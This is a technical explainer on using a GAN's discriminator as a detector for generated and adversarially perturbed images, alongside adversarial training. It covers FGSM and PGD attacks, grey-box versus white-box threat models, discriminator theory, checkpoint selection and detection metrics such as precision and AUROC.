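# Using a GAN's Discriminator to Detect Generated and Adversarial Inputs, with Adversarial Training as a Second Layer

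## The two-layer defence and the inputs it is meant to stop

A generative adversarial network (GAN) is a pair of neural networks trained against each other. The generator turns random numbers into fake data, such as images, and the discriminator scores how likely an input is to be real rather than generated. Most people who train a GAN keep only the generator. The defence examined here also uses the discriminator, placing it in front of a classifier to block inputs with suspicious scores. Adversarial training provides a second layer of defence against inputs that get past the discriminator. It involves training a network on new attacks made against that network at each step.

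Suppose the classifier sorts animal photographs, and three pictures of a cat arrive. One is an ordinary photograph. Another came out of a generator, so the cat in it never existed. The last is a photograph that an attacker has altered, too slightly for a person to notice, in a way that makes the classifier answer "dog". The discriminator gives every picture a score between 0 and 1, with high scores for real-looking ones, and the operator has chosen 0.5 as the threshold below which the system flags an input. (The scores here are made-up numbers.)

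The ordinary photograph scores 0.9, passes, and gets the label "cat". The generated picture scores 0.2 and the altered photograph scores 0.4, so the system flags both and returns no label for either. The operator decides what happens to a flagged input. *Anomaly Detection of Adversarial Examples using Class-conditional Generative Adversarial Networks* (Wang, Miller and Kesidis, 2021) suggests answering "don't know" or passing the input to a more robust decision method.

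Now suppose the discriminator does worse and gives both unwanted pictures 0.7, so both reach the classifier. An ordinary classifier would label the altered photograph "dog", but adversarial training is meant to make the classifier label it "cat", and if that works, the attack fails. The classifier also labels the generated picture "cat", which is correct but doesn't help an operator who wanted to keep fakes out, so the discriminator is effectively the only layer of defence against generated inputs.

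### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

The altered cat is an adversarial example: an input changed slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong. "Slightly" needs a number, and the usual one is the perturbation budget, ε, the largest change the attacker may make to any single pixel value. In symbols, with $x$ for the original image and $x'$ for the altered one,

$$\|x' - x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon,$$

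where the left-hand side is the largest change anywhere in the image. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, treat the set of allowed changes as part of the definition of the attack, and choose it to stand in for "looks the same to a person". It is a rough stand-in. Turning a picture by two degrees looks harmless and can still break the budget, which is why Radanliev, Santos and Maple (2026), in *Threats and vulnerabilities in artificial intelligence and agentic AI models*, list such geometric changes as a separate kind of attack.

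A common budget for small colour photographs is ε = 8/255. An 8-bit image stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255. Software often divides these by 255, so the budget allows a change of up to eight steps in either direction. A red value of 120 can end up anywhere from 112 to 128. A red value of 3 can rise to 11 but fall only to 0, because the attacker has to clip the result to the range of a valid image, as *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) explains. Eight steps is about 3% of the full range, which is hard to see, but the attacker can change every value by that much at once, and a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels (the size used in CIFAR-10, a standard test set) has 3,072 values.

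The number given for a perturbation budget depends on how the software scales pixel values. *GAT* (2019), which trains detectors on attacked images, uses ε = 8 for CIFAR-10 on the 0–255 scale. The same change is 16/255 on a scale from −1 to 1, which is also in use. The best-known adversarial example, a panda that a classifier labels "gibbon" (reproduced in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text*, 2019), had a budget of 0.007. On that classifier's scale, this was one step between adjacent pixel values in an 8-bit image.

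Such small changes matter because their effects add up across many inputs, as Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) explain in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. Much of a neural network's computation consists of multiplying inputs by weights and adding the results. If an attacker moves each of $n$ inputs by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, and the weights have average size $m$, the sum increases by $\varepsilon m n$. With 3,072 inputs, weights of size 0.01 and ε = 8/255, the increase is about 0.96. Random noise of the same size would typically change the sum by only about 0.02, because most of it cancels out. The attacker can therefore use very small changes, but needs to know in which direction to move each input.

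### Two ways of making adversarial examples

The gradient gives the direction. Let $L(\theta, x, y)$ be the classifier's loss, a number that grows as the classifier with weights $\theta$ gets further from the correct label $y$ on image $x$. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy introduced, is

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

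The attacker calculates once whether raising or lowering each pixel value would increase the loss, then moves each value by the full ε in that direction.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats this in smaller steps of size α:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y))\big).$$

After each step the attacker recalculates the gradient at the new image, and the projection Π moves any pixel value outside the budget back to its edge. PGD usually starts from a random point within the budget, and a careful attacker runs it several times from different starts. Papers also use the basic iterative method (BIM), which is the same procedure starting from the original image. *GAT*, for example, uses 40 steps of 0.5 and a budget of 8 on the 0–255 scale. Forty such steps could move a pixel value by up to 20, so the attack has more than enough steps to reach the edge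 of the budget and change course.

Both formulas are for an attacker who accepts any wrong label. An attacker who wants a specific label, such as "dog", lowers the loss for that label instead, so the plus sign becomes a minus. Wang and colleagues print this version of FGSM. They also use the Carlini–Wagner attack, which has no fixed limit on the size of the change. It searches for a small change that produces the wrong label, and a separate setting controls how confident the classifier must be in that label.

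### The GAN game

The discriminator's training involves none of these attacks. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, compare the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police, with each side's progress forcing the other to improve. Write $G(z)$ for the image that the generator makes from random numbers $z$, and $D(x)$ for the discriminator's score, read as the probability that $x$ is real. The objective is

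$$\min_G \max_D V, \quad \text{where} \quad V = \underset{\text{real } x}{\mathrm{mean}}\, \log D(x) \; + \; \underset{\text{random } z}{\mathrm{mean}}\, \log\big(1 - D(G(z))\big).$$

The first term is the average of $\log D(x)$ over real images, and it is high when real images get scores near 1. The second is high when generated images get scores near 0. Training adjusts the discriminator to raise the total and the generator to lower it. The generator affects only the second term, which it lowers by producing images that the discriminator scores as real.

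If a discriminator gives a real photograph 0.9 and a fake 0.1, each term of its objective is about −0.11, close to the maximum of zero. If the generator improves until the fake scores 0.9, the second term falls to about −2.3, and the next update to the discriminator will push that score down again. In practice, training alternates between the two networks, and the original experiments used one discriminator update for each generator update. Early in training, the fakes are so poor that the second term gives the generator almost no gradient, so engineers commonly train the generator to maximise $\log D(G(z))$ instead.

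If GAN training reached its ideal end, the fakes would match the real data and the discriminator could only guess, which is a problem for a detector. The next section covers what the score measures before and at that point. The discriminator is trained only on real images and the output of one particular generator, so its training includes no adversarial examples.

### Using the score to detect anomalies

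The argument for using the discriminator on adversarial examples anyway comes from anomaly detection. An anomaly detector learns what normal data look like and flags inputs that differ, so it doesn't need examples of every kind of abnormal input. It gives each input an anomaly score and compares that score with a threshold to decide whether to flag the input. The alternative is to train a network to recognise known attacks. Wang and colleagues object that such a network may not generalise to attacks missing from its training data, and attackers can invent new ones.

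A retained discriminator fits this scheme imperfectly. Real images serve as the normal data, but the discriminator learns about them by contrast with the generator's fakes, and the training objective doesn't directly set its score for a photograph with a few thousand tiny changes. Santhanam and Grnarova (2018), in *Defending Against Adversarial Attacks by Leveraging an Entire GAN*, postulate that adversarial examples lie outside the "data manifold", the thin region of all possible images where real ones are found, and that the discriminator can detect this. Their method, *cowboy*, uses the discriminator as GAN training leaves it and requires no change to the classifier. Neither the GAN nor the classifier is trained on adversarial examples.

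Other GAN defences rely on the generator. Defense-GAN, for example, searches for a generated image close to the input and gives that to the classifier instead, which is meant to remove the perturbation. *AEGIS* (2026) describes direct detection with discriminators as the more recent line of work, but argues that most such detectors suit only the attack scenarios they were designed for.

### Grey-box and white-box attacks

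A detector's effectiveness depends on what the attacker knows about it. Here, a grey-box attack is one in which the attacker knows the classifier fully, including its weights, but does not know the detector. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the classifier, the detector and the threshold.

The difference is easy to see with the altered cat. A grey-box attacker runs PGD on the classifier until it answers "dog", submits the picture, and takes whatever score the discriminator happens to give it. A white-box attacker can calculate gradients for the discriminator as well, since it is a neural network like any other, and can search within the budget for a single image $x'$ that satisfies

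$$f(x') \ne y \quad \text{and} \quad D(x') \ge \tau,$$

where $f$ is the classifier and τ the threshold. Someone who only wants to pass off a generated picture has an easier job. The label does not matter, so raising the score is enough.

Wang and colleagues use the two terms in this way, and *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images* (2019) likewise calls an attacker who knows the underlying model but not the detector "gray-box". Many papers do not, so a reader who relies on the label alone will often be misled. Santhanam and Grnarova call an attack white-box if it can access the classifier's weights and gradients. The attacks they describe target the classifier and do not account for the discriminator, so they are grey-box by the definitions above. The 2026 review by Radanliev and colleagues also defines white-box attacks by knowledge of the target model and does not mention a detector.

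*Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2021) handles this better by using two scales. It classes the attacker's knowledge of the classifier as white, grey or black box, and knowledge of the detector as zero, limited or perfect. A "white box" attack by a "zero knowledge" adversary in that survey is therefore a grey-box attack in this report. The survey's own "gray box" attacker has the training data but doesn't know the classifier's architecture. *Resisting Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks using Diverse Decision Boundaries* (2022) calls an attacker "black-box" if they build adversarial examples for the classifier without knowing that a detector is in place.

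If an attack chose its perturbation without using the detector, the test was not white-box in the sense used here, even if the paper calls it that. Zhang, Lambotharan and colleagues (2024), in *A Hybrid Training-time and Run-time Defense Against Adversarial Attacks in Modulation Classification*, applied this criterion to an earlier defence for radio signals. Its designers had computed their attacks from the classifier alone, so Zhang and colleagues reclassified the test as grey-box and wrote a new attack that took the detector into account.

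### What each layer is supposed to contribute

Zhang and colleagues' system has the same two-part layout as the defence examined here, but uses a different detector. The classifier undergoes adversarial training before deployment, and at run time a separate component rejects any signal that it cannot assign to a class with enough confidence. They expect the two parts to help each other because adversarial training should move the classifier's decision boundaries further from the data. An attacker would then need a larger perturbation to get a confident wrong answer, and larger perturbations are harder to hide.

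The argument does not automatically apply to a retained discriminator. Zhang and colleagues' detector uses the classifier's internal features, so better separation between classes helps it directly. A discriminator scores the image without using the classifier's boundaries, so it benefits only if larger perturbations lower that score, which a white-box attacker will try to keep high.

The order of the layers can vary. In the survey by Aldahdooh and colleagues, detectors reject a suspicious input before it reaches the classifier, as in the cat example. Wang and colleagues have to run the classifier first because their detection method uses the label it assigns. Their discriminator, which comes from a GAN trained with class labels, scores how real the image looks and how well it fits each class. They combine the realness score with the score for the class that the classifier named. If the classifier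 labels an altered cat image "dog", the image might get a high realness score, but it should get a low score for "dog".

A designer can apply adversarial training to the classifier, the discriminator or both. Training the classifier uses perturbations that raise the classification loss, and teaches it to keep the correct label, but leaves the discriminator open to a white-box attacker. Training the discriminator uses perturbations that push its score the wrong way, for instance by making a fake look real, and teaches it to keep rejecting the fake. The detectors in *GAT* are trained in this general way, with PGD supplying the attacks. If both networks are trained, a white-box attacker has to find one perturbation that fools two hardened networks. Some papers also use "adversarial training" to mean the contest between generator and discriminator. That is a different process, because the generator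 produces whole images from random numbers and nobody searches for perturbations within a budget around a real photograph.

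## What the score of a retained discriminator measures

A discriminator's score for an input compares how often similar inputs appear in the real data with how often the generator produces them. This comparison is the right one for separating real pictures from that generator's fakes. It is less suited to an adversarially altered cat photograph, which comes from neither source, and much of the research on retained discriminators tries to compensate for this.

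### The optimal discriminator

Let $p_{\text{data}}(x)$ be the density of real data at $x$, meaning how thickly real images cluster around that point in the space of all images. Let $p_g(x)$ be the same for the generator's output. The two averages in the GAN objective then combine into one integral:

$$V = \int \Big[\, p_{\text{data}}(x)\,\log D(x) + p_g(x)\,\log\big(1 - D(x)\big) \Big]\,dx.$$

Hold the generator fixed, and suppose that the discriminator can take any value at each $x$ without affecting its value anywhere else. The best discriminator then maximises the bracket separately at every point. Write $a$ and $b$ for the two densities at some $x$, and $y$ for the score there, so that the bracket is $a\log y + b\log(1-y)$. Its slope is $a/y - b/(1-y)$, which starts positive, falls as $y$ grows, and reaches zero at $y = a/(a+b)$. This gives the result that Goodfellow and colleagues proved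 in 2014:

$$D^*(x) = \frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_{\text{data}}(x) + p_g(x)}.$$

$D^*(x)$ is the probability that an image $x$ is real, given that it was picked at random from a mix of equal numbers of real and generated images. An actual discriminator only approximates this probability. Nobody knows the densities of real and generated images, as *Improving Generalization and Stability of Generative Adversarial Networks* (2019) explains, so engineers fit a network to a finite set of samples.

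The formula rearranges to

$$\log\frac{D^*(x)}{1 - D^*(x)} = \log\frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_g(x)}.$$

The left-hand side is the logit, the raw number that a discriminator typically computes before converting it to a value between 0 and 1. *Deciding When to Switch* (2026), which is about when to stop updating the discriminator and turn to the generator, likewise concludes that a discriminator should approximate this log density ratio. The score depends only on the ratio, so an input that is a million times rarer than a typical photograph, both in the real data and in the generator's output, would get the same score as that photograph.

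With a perfect generator, $p_g = p_{\text{data}}$ and the formula gives 1/2 for every input. The objective then equals −log 4, or about −1.39. For any other generator, Goodfellow and colleagues show that the best discriminator raises the objective above −log 4 by twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions that is zero only when they are identical. The discriminator's ability to separate real from fake therefore depends entirely on the generator's remaining faults. Training a good generator means removing those faults, so someone who wants a detector has to stop before they disappear or find other bad examples. Kong and Ramanan (2021) note in *OpenGAN* that real GAN training hardly ever reaches the perfect end point. This helps the defence, but it doesn't settle how close the generator can get before the discriminator stops being useful as a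 detector.

### An example with two bell curves

Suppose that each input is a single number. Real inputs follow N(0,1), the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The generator is slightly off and produces N(1,1), the same curve moved one unit to the right. Dividing one density by the other gives $p_g(x)/p_{\text{data}}(x) = \exp(x - 0.5)$, so

$$D^*(x) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(x - 0.5)}.$$

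With a score threshold of 0.5, the system accepts every $x$ below 0.5. It therefore accepts about 69% of real data, for a false positive rate of 31%, and detects 69% of generated data. No other detector could catch more of this generated data at the same false positive rate. If the generator improves until its mean is 0.1, the optimal discriminator at the same threshold accepts only 52% of real data and detects 52% of generated data, which is barely better than chance.

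Real data fall to $x = -5$ or below about once in 3.5 million draws, so an anomaly detector should flag that value. The discriminator instead gives it $1/(1 + e^{-5.5})$, or about 0.996, because the score reflects only the ratio of the real density to the generator's, and the generator produces values near −5 about 245 times less often than the real data do. The most common real value, $x = 0$, scores only 0.62. At $x = 5$, which is exactly as rare as −5 in the real data, the score is 0.011.

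This discriminator has learned that fakes lie to the right, so it gives low scores to unusual inputs there and very high scores to unusual inputs on the left. This weakens the argument for using the score to detect adversarial examples. Even if these examples lie off the data manifold, as Santhanam and Grnarova postulate, they get low scores only if the generator's fakes tend to lie off it in the same direction.

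### Inputs unlike anything in training

In the bell-curve example, the formula gives a definite value at −5 because neither density reaches zero. An image can fall where both densities are zero, and there the formula becomes 0/0. Such a point contributes nothing to $V$, so any score there is equally good. Goodfellow and colleagues note in their proof that the discriminator does not need to be defined outside the regions that contain real or generated data.

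A trained network still returns a number for such an input. The number depends on the network's architecture, its initial weights and what it learned from other inputs, and no training example corrects it. Limited data cause much the same problem even where the densities are above zero. A set of 50,000 draws from N(0,1) has only about a 1.4% chance of containing any value below −5, so a discriminator trained on it would have to extrapolate there. If its logit were linear in $x$, its score at $x = -5$ would be roughly 0.996, but a more flexible network could return almost any score.

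Berg, Felsberg and Ahlberg (2020), in *Unsupervised Adversarial Learning of Anomaly Detection in the Wild*, cite an earlier paper that rejected discriminators as anomaly detectors because GAN training never prepares them for anomalies from a different distribution. In their own experiments, adding a discriminator term to the anomaly score did not improve detection.

### Wasserstein critics and other objectives

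The formula for $D^*$ holds for the logarithmic objective above, and other objectives give the score a different meaning. *Robust GANs against Dishonest Adversaries* (2018) analyses a family of objectives for which the best discriminator returns 1 where real data are denser than generated data and 0 where they are less dense. In the bell-curve example, every input below 0.5 would score 1 and every input above 0.5 would score 0, so an operator could not trade false positives against detections by moving the threshold.

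A more common replacement is the Wasserstein GAN, whose discriminator people often call a critic. A critic $f$ returns any real number instead of a probability. Training maximises

$$\underset{\text{real } x}{\mathrm{mean}}\, f(x) \;-\; \underset{\text{random } z}{\mathrm{mean}}\, f(G(z)),$$

subject to a limit on how steeply $f$ may change: its slope can be at most 1. In practice, a penalty on the critic's gradient enforces the limit approximately.

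For the two bell curves, the best critic is $f(x) = -x + c$ for any constant $c$. The constant cancels out of the objective, so the critic has no natural equivalent of the 0.5 threshold, and the operator has to set one from the critic's scores on clean data. The critic still has the blind spot on the left. With $c = 0$, the input −5 scores 5, far higher than ordinary real data. A perfect generator causes a slightly different failure from before, because every allowed critic then achieves a difference of zero. Training therefore doesn't favor any of them, and the scores need not even settle on a constant.

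The slope limit also restricts how much a small perturbation can change the score. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 moves the image a straight-line distance of about 1.74, so a critic that obeyed the limit exactly could not change its score by more than 1.74. This would make the score harder for an attacker to manipulate, but it would also make small attacks harder for the operator to detect.

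A critic's score has no upper limit, so a detector can treat very high scores as suspicious, as well as very low ones. Kailasanathan, Clements and colleagues (2025) do this in *Quantum enhanced ensemble GANs for anomaly detection in continuous biomanufacturing*. They trained small Wasserstein GANs on 1,000 simulated runs of a drug-production process, discarded the generators, and kept the critics. Each critic flags a run whose score falls in the top or bottom tail of that critic's scores for normal runs. The system combines 30 or 60 critics and raises an alarm if any one of them flags the run. They reason that each critic has learned a different boundary from a different generator.

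The anomalies were small drops in the feed's lactose concentration, from 20 grams per litre to 19.9 or 19.7. Kailasanathan and colleagues report areas under a curve on a scale where perfect detection is 0.5 and guessing is 0.125, which is consistent with measuring the area only over false positive rates from 0 to 50%. Dividing by 0.5 gives the average detection rate over that range, which was 56% for 30 ordinary critics and 70% for 60, compared with 25% for guessing. Feeding the generators random numbers from a simulated quantum processor raised the rates to 82% for 30 critics and 86% for 60, possibly because it made the generators' fakes more varied.

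Flagging both tails fixes the problem at −5 and covers other strange inputs on the left, but it catches fewer of the N(1,1) fakes. If the operator of the bell-curve detector allows a false positive rate of 5%, flagging only the right tail catches 26% of these fakes, while splitting the 5% between both tails catches 17%.

### Choosing the checkpoint

Discriminator checkpoints saved after different epochs, or passes through the training data, can differ greatly as detectors. Kong and Ramanan studied how to pick one for flagging images from classes that a classifier was never trained on. They trained an ordinary GAN on normal images, then kept the checkpoint that best separated normal images from a validation set of real outliers. They used the outliers only to choose the checkpoint, never to update the weights. They also tried the last checkpoint and the one with the lowest training error,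 and neither worked.

Their own plots don't fit very well with one explanation they give, that training eventually leaves the discriminator unable to tell real from fake. Over 50 epochs on three datasets, the discriminators easily recognised the generator's fakes, and how well they did so was unrelated to how well they recognised real outliers. A discriminator near the ideal end of training would fail at both. It looks more like the scores drift in regions that training does not constrain, and some checkpoints happen to rank real outliers correctly.

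The results use AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a random normal input as more normal than a random outlier. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Kong and Ramanan took six CIFAR-10 classes as normal and the other four as outliers. The selected discriminator reached 0.971 on pixels and 0.973 on features, the numbers the classifier computes just before its final layer. A simple baseline that uses the classifier's confidence in its top class reached 0.757. However, Kong and Ramanan measured performance on the same validation images they had used to choose the discriminator checkpoint, which inflates the discriminator's scores.

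Another of their experiments avoids that problem. Normal images came from Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, and outliers came from four other datasets. They chose the checkpoint using outliers from one dataset and tested it on each of the others. AUROC averaged 0.944 for pixel discriminators and 0.980 for feature discriminators over the twelve combinations of different selection and test datasets. The one bad failure was a pixel discriminator selected with CIFAR-10 outliers, which scored 0.550 on handwritten digits. A pixel classifier trained directly on the outliers averaged only 0.51 on outliers from new datasets. Some of the gap may come from using the classifier's last checkpoint rather than a selected one, but the result suggests that a few real outliers can be more useful for selecting a discriminator than for training one.

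Others have not reproduced these high scores. In *OpenOOD v1.5*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) tested about 40 detection methods under the same rules. They used 1,000 outlier images from 20 categories to choose checkpoints, and kept those categories out of the test. They also list OpenGAN among earlier works that tuned their settings on test samples.

| Test | Selected discriminator (AUROC) | Classifier confidence (AUROC) |
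|---|---|---|
| Kong and Ramanan: six CIFAR-10 classes against the other four | 0.973 | 0.757 |
| Kong and Ramanan: Tiny ImageNet against new datasets | 0.980 | 0.754 |
| Kong and Ramanan: unfamiliar objects in street scenes | 0.709 | 0.721 |
| Zhang, Yang and colleagues: CIFAR-10 against similar / dissimilar images | 0.537 / 0.546 | 0.880 / 0.907 |
| Zhang, Yang and colleagues: CIFAR-100 against similar / dissimilar images | 0.660 / 0.679 | 0.803 / 0.778 |
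| Zhang, Yang and colleagues: 200 ImageNet classes against similar / dissimilar images | 0.598 / 0.732 | 0.833 / 0.901 |

(The discriminators in Kong and Ramanan's rows work on features.)

In the rerun, the discriminator performed close to chance on CIFAR-10 and worse than the simple baseline everywhere. Reusing validation images for testing can't be the whole explanation, because Kong and Ramanan's cross-dataset test kept validation and test images separate. Instability probably contributes, since the score on dissimilar CIFAR-10 outliers had a standard deviation of 0.155 over three training runs. A retained discriminator therefore seems to need careful checkpoint selection to work at all, and may not work even then.

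For the two-layer defence, the validation outliers would be attacked photographs or fakes from other generators. Selecting the discriminator on PGD images, for example, brings back some of the dependence on known attacks that anomaly detection was supposed to avoid. Kong and Ramanan warn that a biased validation set could be catastrophic, and they leave robustness to adversarial perturbations for future work.

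Recent work still chooses checkpoints in much the same way. *SAGEGAN* (2026), an anomaly detector for images, selects a checkpoint from the first 500 epochs by validation AUROC, which requires labelled anomalies, and fixes the threshold before the final test. *Quantum-Assisted Generative Anomaly Detection* (2026) uses the same networks, checks validation AUROC every five epochs and keeps the best checkpoint. Its anomaly score depends only partly on the discriminator, because it adds the negative of the discriminator's logit to a reconstruction error, which measures how badly the generator reproduces the image.

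*Evaluating GAN-LSTM for Smart Meter Anomaly Detection in Power Systems* (2026) describes a method that doesn't need labelled anomalies: training for a fixed 20 epochs and checking, among other things, that the discriminator's accuracy on real and generated data stays between 50% and 90%. This should reveal a training run that has gone wrong, but given Kong and Ramanan's plots, there is little reason to expect it to find the best detector.

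The discriminator can also become too strong for the generator. *Uncertainty-Aware Ankle Exoskeleton Control* (2025) uses a discriminator's output directly to judge whether an input resembles the training data. The researchers had to limit the discriminator with fewer updates, a lower learning rate and a constraint on its weights. Even then, the GAN was the hardest to tune of the architectures they tried, and it did worse than their ensemble methods.

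### Training against an older, worse generator

Another remedy is to stop the generator from improving. In *Old is Gold*, Zaheer, Lee and colleagues (2020) use a generator that tries to reconstruct images from noisy copies. After 20 to 30 epochs of ordinary adversarial training, they freeze the generator and retrain only the discriminator for 75 more iterations. In this phase, the discriminator learns to separate good images, which are real images and the current generator's reconstructions, from bad ones.

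Zaheer and colleagues use two kinds of bad examples. The first are reconstructions by a copy of the generator saved after the first epoch, when its output was still poor. To make the second, they average two of these reconstructions and pass the blend through the current generator, to imitate its output on an unfamiliar input. In the formula, $p_g$ becomes the density of a fixed collection of bad images. This density no longer moves towards $p_{\text{data}}$, so further training does not push the scores towards 1/2.

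Zaheer and colleagues tested this on UCSD Ped2, a set of surveillance videos in which pedestrians are normal and bicycles, skateboards and vehicles are anomalies. Using both the old generator's reconstructions and the blends raised AUROC from 0.929 to 0.981. The reconstructions alone raised it to 0.951, and the blends alone to 0.959. The kind of bad example matters a great deal, since adding the blends without passing them through the current generator lowered AUROC to 0.885, below the starting point.

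The gain in stability may be more useful than the gain in accuracy. Before the extra phase, performance swung widely even between consecutive epochs. Afterwards it was high and steady regardless of when the first phase stopped, and the method also worked with old generators from any of the first ten epochs. This would help an operator who has no labelled anomalies, because the choice of checkpoint matters much less.

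It is less clear that the method would detect adversarial examples. Its score is $D(G(x))$, the discriminator's output for the reconstruction, whereas the defence examined here scores $x$ itself. A generator trained to remove noise might smooth away a perturbation of 8/255 before the discriminator receives the image. The tests cover unfamiliar objects and digits, which the generator reconstructs badly for more obvious reasons.

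### Surrounding the real data

Worse fakes don't help at $x = -5$ if they all lie on the right. The generator would have to produce data on both sides. Suppose that it produces N(0,2²), a bell curve with the same centre as the real data but twice as wide. The optimal discriminator is then

$$D^*(x) = \frac{1}{1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\exp(3x^2/8)}.$$

This gives 0.67 at $x = 0$ and about 0.0002 at both −5 and 5, so the score now falls as inputs move away from the real data in either direction. With a threshold of 0.5, the system accepts 83% of real data. It rejects only half of the generator's output, because much of that output overlaps the real data, but the generator is used here to train the discriminator to recognize where the real data end.

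*STEP-GAN* (2020) is designed to produce this kind of spread, and *A step-by-step training method for multi generator GANs* (Adiban, Siniscalchi and Salvi, 2023) gives fuller results. The method trains several generators against one discriminator, which classifies each input as real or as the output of a particular generator. Generators that make similar fakes are hard to tell apart, so this pushes them towards different parts of the data. The method also pauses the generators' training whenever the discriminator's success rate on either real or generated inputs falls below a set level. This keeps the generators from completely fooling the discriminator, and their output stays more spread out than the real data. In a simulation with five clusters of real data, four generators covered all five clusters and some of the space around them.

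Adiban and colleagues trained the discriminator only on normal records and tested it on data from a power system and from network traffic. With one generator, accuracy was 65.7% on the power data and 76.3% on the network data. It rose to 88.2% and 90.1% with two generators, and to 99.5% and 97.2% with ten. Attacks make up 71% of the power dataset, so if the test records had the same mix, flagging every record would have been more accurate on the power data than the single-generator discriminator.

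As with OpenGAN, labelled anomalies help to choose the settings. Adiban and colleagues selected the number of generators and the pause levels on development data. With ten generators, lowering the pause levels from 0.9 to 0.6 reduced accuracy on the power development set from 98.6% to 75.0%. With the chosen settings, they got an average AUROC of 0.871 on seven further datasets, higher than that of the other GAN methods they compared. This suggests that the settings carry over to some extent.

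All these inputs are rows of numbers with at most 500 columns. Surrounding real photographs with fakes is much harder, because a CIFAR-10 image can depart from the real data in 3,072 directions and a handful of generators will cover few of them. Adiban and colleagues also assume that an incompletely trained generator covers roughly the same region as the real data, with longer tails. They warn that the discriminator's boundaries may be unreliable if it doesn't. Adversarial examples are especially hard to detect because they lie so close to real images. The discriminator would learn that boundary only if a generator produced fakes within a few steps in pixel value of real photographs.

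### Contaminated training data

So far, the real training data have contained only normal inputs. If they also contain anomalies, the discriminator learns to treat those as real. In the first pair of bell curves, $x = 5$ scores 0.011. If 2% of the "real" training data came from a stray cluster centred on 5 and the generator stayed the same, the optimal score at 5 would rise to 0.98. The cluster is small, but the generator produces almost nothing there, so most training inputs near 5 are labelled "real". A generator that learned to copy the cluster would bring the score back down.

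Berg and colleagues measured the effect of such contamination on GAN-based anomaly detection. In one experiment, CIFAR-10 photographs of cars were normal and photographs from the other nine classes were anomalies. Their method's AUROC was 0.72 with clean training data and 0.64 with 2% anomalies in the training data. In a set of microscope images, where cells were normal and debris was anomalous, AUROC fell only from 0.90 to 0.89. The car experiment had 5,000 normal training images and the cell experiment more than 500,000, which may account for some of the difference.

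This is indirect evidence about a retained discriminator, because Berg and colleagues discard theirs after training. They score an image by how well the generator reproduces it and by where a separate network places it in the generator's input space. Contamination affects their score through the generator and that network, whereas a retained discriminator learns from the mislabelled images directly.

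## Setting the threshold and reading the accuracy figure

The operator has to choose a threshold before a discriminator's score can be used to block inputs. The accuracy reported in a paper depends on the discriminator, the threshold, and the share of attacked inputs in the test set, which the researcher chooses. If 1% of the test inputs are attacked, a detector that flags nothing has an accuracy of 99%. A detector that catches every attack can have an accuracy of 75% if it also flags many clean inputs.

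### Detection rate, false positive rate, precision and accuracy

Suppose 10,000 inputs reach a detector and an attacker has altered 1% of them. The detector flags 95% of the altered inputs and 5% of the clean ones.

| | Attacked | Clean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | 495 | 590 |
| Accepted | 5 | 9,405 | 9,410 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The detection rate, often called recall or the true positive rate, is the share of attacked inputs that the detector flags, here 95 out of 100. The false positive rate is the share of clean inputs that it flags, here 495 out of 9,900, or 5%. Precision is the share of flagged inputs that were attacked, here 95 out of 590, or about 16%, so roughly five alarms in six are false. Accuracy is the share of all inputs that the detector classifies correctly, here (95 + 9,405) out of 10,000, or 95%.

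A detector that never flags anything handles all 9,900 clean inputs correctly and has an accuracy of 99%.

On a test set of 5,000 attacked and 5,000 clean inputs, the same detector catches 4,750 attacks and raises 250 false alarms. Its accuracy is still 95%, but its precision is now also 95%, and the accuracy of the detector that never flags anything falls to 50%. Test sets in this field are often close to evenly split. Wang and colleagues, for example, test on clean images and successfully attacked versions of them.

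If π is the attacked share of the inputs, $d$ the detection rate and $f$ the false positive rate, then

$$\text{accuracy} = \pi d + (1-\pi)(1-f), \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi) f}.$$

Accuracy stayed at 95% in the example only because the detector was right equally often on attacked and clean inputs. A detector with a 50% detection rate and a 1% false positive rate has an accuracy of 98.5% when 1% of inputs are attacked, and 74.5% when half are.

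The base-rate fallacy is judging a detector without accounting for how rare attacks are. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) revisits Stefan Axelsson's 2000 argument that a useful network intrusion detector needs a very low false positive rate as well as a high detection rate. According to the review, most machine-learning detectors raise around one false alarm per hundred harmless inputs, with rare exceptions at one per thousand. If one input in 10,000 is an attack, a detector with a 95% detection rate and a 1% false positive rate raises about a hundred false alarms for every attack it catches.

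Accuracy can also hide a large change in the number of missed attacks. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) describes a test of an Android malware classifier on 10,000 harmless apps and 1,000 malicious ones. When the malware came from the same app store as the harmless apps, instead of from other stores, the detection rate fell from 96.4% to 84.6%. Accuracy fell only from 99.4% to 98.0%, because malware was a small share of the data. The paper also reviews 30 papers from leading security conferences and finds that more than half used unsuitable performance measures, at least in part.

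Balanced accuracy and the F1 score are also common summaries. Balanced accuracy is the average of $d$ and $1-f$, so it doesn't change with the mix, and a detector that never flags anything gets 50%. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and detection rate, so it is low if either is low. F1 also depends on the mix. It is 28% in the first example and 95% on the half-and-half test set.

### The ROC curve and its area

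Each threshold gives a detection rate and a false positive rate. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the first against the second for all thresholds, from one that flags nothing to one that flags everything. A detector that flags inputs at random gives a diagonal line, because it flags the same share of attacked and clean inputs. The area under the curve is the AUROC from the previous section.

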